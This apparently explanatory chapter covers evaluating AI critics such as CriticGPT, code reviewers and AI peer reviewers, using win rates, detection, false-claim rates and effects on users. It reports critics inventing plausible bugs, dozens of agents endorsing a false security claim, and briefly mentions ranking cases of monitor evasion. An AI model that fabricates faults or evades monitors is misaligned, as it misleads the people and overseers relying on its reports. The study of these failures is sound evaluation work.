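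Comparison suits this task because the evaluator already knows that each case is a failure and can show the judges the full record, so they only have to say which of two cases is worse. Kinnear and colleagues recommend ten comparisons per case, so ranking the 95 or so severe cases of monitor evasion would take about 950 judgments. Harm and dishonesty should be separate questions because an accident can do more damage than a lie.

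The ranking is more useful if it includes a few anchors, such as a case that took five minutes to repair and one that permanently destroyed a customer's records. The evaluator can then report how many failures per 10,000 sessions were at least as bad as each anchor. Suppose model A has 12 failures per 10,000 sessions and model B has four. If only one of A's failures ranks as worse than the destroyed records but all four of B's do, a hospital should probably choose A, even though A fails more often.

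Some properties are also matters of degree, with no clear event to count. Chang, Piff and colleagues, in *EigenBench*, have models judge one another's responses on traits such as kindness. They arrange the results in a table T, in which each row contains one judge's relative preferences among the models. The scores t are the solution to

t = tT

A model's score is the average support it receives from all the judges, weighted by each judge's own score. A model that others consider kind therefore has more say about which models are kind. This avoids relying on a single judge, but it assumes that kind models are good judges of kindness, and it can't correct a mistaken idea of kindness that all the models share. If they all mistake flattery for kindness, the most flattering model will get the highest score and the most influence.

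Reading two versions' answers to the same prompts side by side can also reveal failures that nobody thought to count. It is a good way to notice a change like the one OpenAI's testers sensed in GPT-4o. An evaluator can then write a test for the change and measure how often it happens.

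## Evaluating AI critics by comparing their critiques

Comparing two outputs reveals a failure only if the reader can recognise it. Developers build AI critics that can point out faults the reader would have missed. Evaluators often test these critics by showing people two critiques and asking which is better. A critique that invents a plausible fault can win if nobody checks the claim.

### How OpenAI tested CriticGPT

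CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI now uses much stronger reviewers, but the evaluation of CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) is still useful because it measured both preference and several other properties of the same critiques.

CriticGPT read a question and ChatGPT's answer, then wrote comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the code. The judges were contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, and they reported a median of five years' experience in Python. They saw four critiques of the same code at once, without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique caught a bug specified in advance, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how concise it was. They also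 rated its overall quality relative to the other three.

The researchers turned these ratings into pairwise results. If critique A scored 5 overall and critique B scored 3, A beat B, and a tie counted as half a win for each. Four critiques give six such results, and the researchers fitted Elo scores to them. Converting ratings to wins and losses discards the size of each gap, so 7 against 1 counts the same as 5 against 4. But it also removes differences between tasks, which is useful because people rate more consistently within one comparison than across many.

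The test code contained natural bugs, which were mistakes by ChatGPT that an earlier contractor had noticed, and planted bugs, which contractors had added to ChatGPT's code on purpose. Contractors also wrote critiques for comparison. They spent about 50 minutes on each and could run the code.

### Preferred more often, wrong more often

On planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs. The margin was smaller on natural bugs. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals for these results, which are widened to the usual 95% in the table.

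| Critiques compared, natural bugs | Win rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | 62.8% | 58–67% |
| People helped by CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57–69% |

The separate ratings were less favourable to CriticGPT. Its critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided people, but they contained many more nitpicks and invented bugs, though fewer than ChatGPT's.

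Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems. Yet their win rate against unaided people was 60.4%, no higher than CriticGPT's 62.8%. Judging by win rates alone, there would be no reason to pay people to check CriticGPT's critiques.

Newer critics show a similar pattern in scientific peer review. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, surveyed authors and reviewers, who rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors in the papers. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own and to dwell on minor issues. The reviews were labeled as AI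 or human, so attitudes to AI may have influenced the ratings.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 individual criticisms of papers in *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best human reviewer of each paper, but its correct criticisms were more often important. The scientists also judged GPT-5.2's review as a whole to be at least as good as that reviewer's on 48.6% of papers. An editor who knew only this last figure couldn't tell that about one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear.

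### Two results that round to 63%

The abstract of the CriticGPT paper reports a 63% preference for model critiques over human critiques on natural errors. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same figure for the preference over ChatGPT's critiques. Both are right, because the paper's appendix reports 62.8% against human critiques and 62.7% against ChatGPT's.

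If CriticGPT beat people and ChatGPT by the same margin on natural bugs, a single Elo scale would rate people and ChatGPT equally, an implication neither account mentions. But ChatGPT's critiques were far less accurate, because it invented problems much more often than people did.

OpenAI's page also says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time." That figure is the 60.4% preference from the table. It doesn't mean that assisted reviewers found 60% more bugs, or that they reached a correct verdict more often.

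### Why the researchers planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues warn that on unmodified answers, style can inflate a critic's preference rate. Contractors may also be unable to check an obscure claim, or may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed. Style also affects LLM judges. In *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a judge model tended to give longer critiques higher scores, although showing it a reference critique made its scoring more reliable.

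Planting a bug in code gives judges a known error to check critiques against. A contractor added a subtle bug, described it as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an LLM critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors who later judged critiques of that code saw the description. They agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the bug, which is close to a factual question, than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more about which critique was better overall than they did for ordinary poor answers with no description, where they often disagreed.

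A reference description covers only known bugs, so a critique gets no credit on this measure for finding a different real bug. Planted bugs can also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In the CriticGPT study, the planted bugs were harder for people to find, partly because a person had already caught every natural bug in the test. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the opposite with computer chip designs. Twelve models reviewed 42 designs, once with a real bug left by a code-writing model and once with a simple planted one. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. A detection rate should therefore come with a description of where the bugs came from.

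### Catching more by claiming more

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented problems. Suppose a piece of code has one serious bug, and each claim a critic makes has a 30% chance of naming it and a 20% chance of being invented. If the claims are independent, the chances add up quickly:

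| Claims in the critique | Chance of naming the bug | Chance of at least one invented problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 76% | 59% |
| 8 | 94% | 83% |

Recall is the share of real faults that a critic finds, and precision is the share of its claims that are true. A win rate combines the two with unstated weights. A judge who has just read a description of the bug will probably prefer the critique that names it and forgive some false claims, but a programmer without that description has to investigate every claim.

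CriticGPT had an adjustable setting for this trade-off. A search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest sum of a reward model's score and a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs and made more false claims. The published win rates therefore come from one setting, at which CriticGPT criticised about four passages per answer. The researchers said they didn't know which setting would be best for training.

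### Testing critics on sound work

Every piece of code in the CriticGPT comparisons had a known bug, so the comparisons couldn't measure how often the critic would report bugs in correct code. Mahmud tested this directly with 114 pairs of chip modules, each containing one correct module and one with a bug. The reviewer saw only one module at a time. The last column of the table below applies the error rates to a realistic workload in which 5% of modules are buggy.

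| Reviewer | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Share of alarms that are real, if 5% are buggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 8% |

GPT-4.1 looks slightly better than Claude Haiku 5.5 when they are compared only on buggy modules. In use, 11 of every 12 alarms from GPT-4.1 would be false, so an engineer would soon stop reading them.

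A critic can also reach a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but identified the actual defect in only 41%. A critic can also identify the defect and still reach the wrong verdict. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 approved 28 faulty patches at its high effort setting, although it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Evaluators should therefore score the verdict and the explanation separately.

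False claims have already caused harm in practice. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the software project curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5%. Agreement among critics offers little protection. In the paper's own work, more than 80 AI agents, including some told to look for flaws in the argument, unanimously endorsed a false claim of a security hole in OpenSSL, which a single practical test disproved.

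OpenAI's later code reviewer gives up some recall for precision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that a comment is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a real bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 6 minutes, the chance has to exceed about 94%. The right balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms also depends on how the critic is used. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from automatic checks during training than from a reviewer that interrupts programmers.

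### Answers that people had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critique identified a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

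This is good evidence that critics can find faults that people overlook, but the 18-point difference doesn't isolate the critic's effect. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Some contractors may also have accepted a false criticism because it sounded convincing. To separate these effects, an evaluator could show the same flagged answers to other reviewers without the critique, then have experts check the disputed ones.

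In the other 76% of flagged cases, the contractor didn't find a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Some of those critiques probably raised valid minor points, so 76% isn't the rate of false claims.

### Preferred critiques and better revisions

A critique often goes to a model that then revises its answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, measure a critique's usefulness by its effect on the revision. For each critique, the model that wrote the original answer writes several revisions, and a judge model compares each with the original. The critique's utility is the revisions' win rate. Yu and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 critic to maximise this number. Human evaluators then compared its critiques with those of three other critics on 200 answers, and separately compared the revisions that resulted. Counting ties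 as half a win, the results were:

| Opponent of the utility-trained critic | Win rate of its critiques | Win rate of the resulting revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the training | 65.5% | 61.3% |
| The same model trained on preferred critiques | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| A Llama 3 model about nine times as large | 75.3% | 59.8% |

Evaluators liked the critiques from preference training nearly as much as those from utility training, and the large model's much less. But all three opponents led to revisions of about the same quality. Yu and colleagues conclude that preferred critiques don't guarantee better revisions. They found that preference training tended to produce thorough analysis with vague suggestions, which may appeal to a reader but be less useful to a model.

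Critique utility is also a pairwise measure and needs a control. When the models revised their answers without a critique, the judge still preferred the revision 72.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% with the utility-trained critic. So most of the apparent benefit came from the second attempt. Tests with answer keys are further evidence that the utility-trained critic helps. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy after revision was 32.3% with the utility-trained critic, 25.4% with the untrained one and 21.9% with the one trained on preferred critiques. Training on preferred critiques did help on some other tests, including an easier set of maths problems.

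### Scoring critiques against human ones

LLM judges often write a critique of both answers before choosing one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge can choose correctly even when its critique is flawed. This was true of 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With only two options, a judge can pick the better answer by luck or for a trivial reason.

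Wang and colleagues instead score the critique by its overlap with a human one. Suppose the human critique makes four core points and the model makes five, three of which match. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. The F1 score, which is high only when both are, is

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

In a small check on 49 critiques, this method agreed with the researchers' verdicts 92% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching. Agreement was 73% when the same model was asked directly whether the critique was sound.

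The method treats the human critique as complete, which it often isn't. In the peer-review study by Kim and colleagues, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and experts judged 82% of those correct. An F1 score would have counted all the unmatched criticisms as errors. Overlap with human critiques is therefore a poor measure of how well a critic finds problems that people miss, which is the main reason to build an AI critic.

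### Critiques of agents' work

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had data scientists grade LLM judges' critiques of agents working on simulated customer-service requests and data-science tasks. The judges examined each step, flagged errors and explained them. The data scientists marked each flag as "spot on", right about the location but poorly reasoned, or something the judge should not have flagged. They agreed well with one another on a shared batch of 15 runs.

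| Judge | Flags | Spot on | Right place, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Qwen3 was the most precise, but GPT-OSS with high reasoning produced 250 spot-on critiques, compared with Qwen3's 148. The judges examined the same steps, so GPT-OSS found and correctly explained more real errors.

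The number of errors it missed is unknown because annotators, to save time, reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged something and graded only the flagged steps. The 250 spot-on critiques would be a recall of 63% if the runs contained 400 real errors, but only 25% if they contained 1,000. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset measures precision and not recall. An evaluator could estimate recall by planting errors in some runs or by having people examine a random sample of unflagged steps.

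In another experiment, a judge could ask a customer-service agent to retry a step once. Giving the judge 20 accurate critiques as examples improved the agent's results by a small but statistically significant amount. Examples of bad critiques, or a mix of good and bad ones, made no clear difference.

### Whether critiques help people judge correctly

The most direct test of CriticGPT's usefulness gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem and 20 minutes to pick the one that passed all the tests, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers had needed many attempts to get a correct solution but sampled only one critique, and the critic couldn't find the bugs in the failing solutions. The result is consistent with the win rates on easier code, but it shows that they don't carry over to problems where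 people most need help.

An average can also hide harm. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that the kinds of AI assistance that helped people most when the model was right also hurt them most when it was wrong. Showing people only the evidence and search results, without the model's verdict, helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two leading answers were 17 points more accurate on questions the model had got right, but not significantly more accurate on those it had got wrong.

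*Confirmation bias* (2025) recommends comparing the accuracy of people assisted by a model with the accuracy of the model alone. If people with a critic are right 80% of the time and the critic's own verdicts are right 85% of the time, the people are making the result worse. Evaluators can also find out which qualities of a critique matter by adding faults to good critiques. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) made human critiques inaccurate, incomplete or unconstructive, one fault at a time, to measure the effect of each.

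Records from real use help, but they are harder to interpret. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's newer reviewer, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. But a programmer may act on a false alarm or ignore a real bug, and neither figure includes bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

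### A minimum report for a critic

A report on a critic needs at least four measurements, because none of them can stand in for another:

- **Win rate** against a named source of critiques, with the treatment of ties and the typical length of each side's critiques.
- **Detection rate** on known faults, separately for natural and planted ones, counting a fault only if the critique describes it correctly.
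- **False-claim rate** on sound work, meaning the share of sound outputs in which the critic alleges a fault that isn't there.
- **Effect on the user**, meaning how much more accurate a person's verdicts or a model's revisions become with the critique than without it, including when the critique is wrong.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) does part of this in its code-auditing tests by reporting a false-positive rate with every recall figure. The labels need checking as well. Mahmud found that six of the original "buggy" modules were correct and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed.

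Suppose reviewers check 1,000 answers, 100 of them faulty, with no critic or with one of two critics:

| | No critic | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against human critiques | – | 65% | 60% |
| Known faults detected | – | 90% | 75% |
| Sound answers with a false claim | – | 40% | 5% |
| Faulty answers the reviewers accept | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Sound answers the reviewers reject | 45 | 135 | 54 |

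Critic A has the higher win rate and detects more faults, but reviewers make 155 mistakes with its help, compared with 95 on their own and 84 with critic B. A could still be the right choice for code that controls a medical device. Reviewers using A accept ten fewer faulty answers than those using B but reject 81 more sound ones, so A is the better choice if accepting a faulty answer is more than about eight times as harmful as rejecting a sound one.
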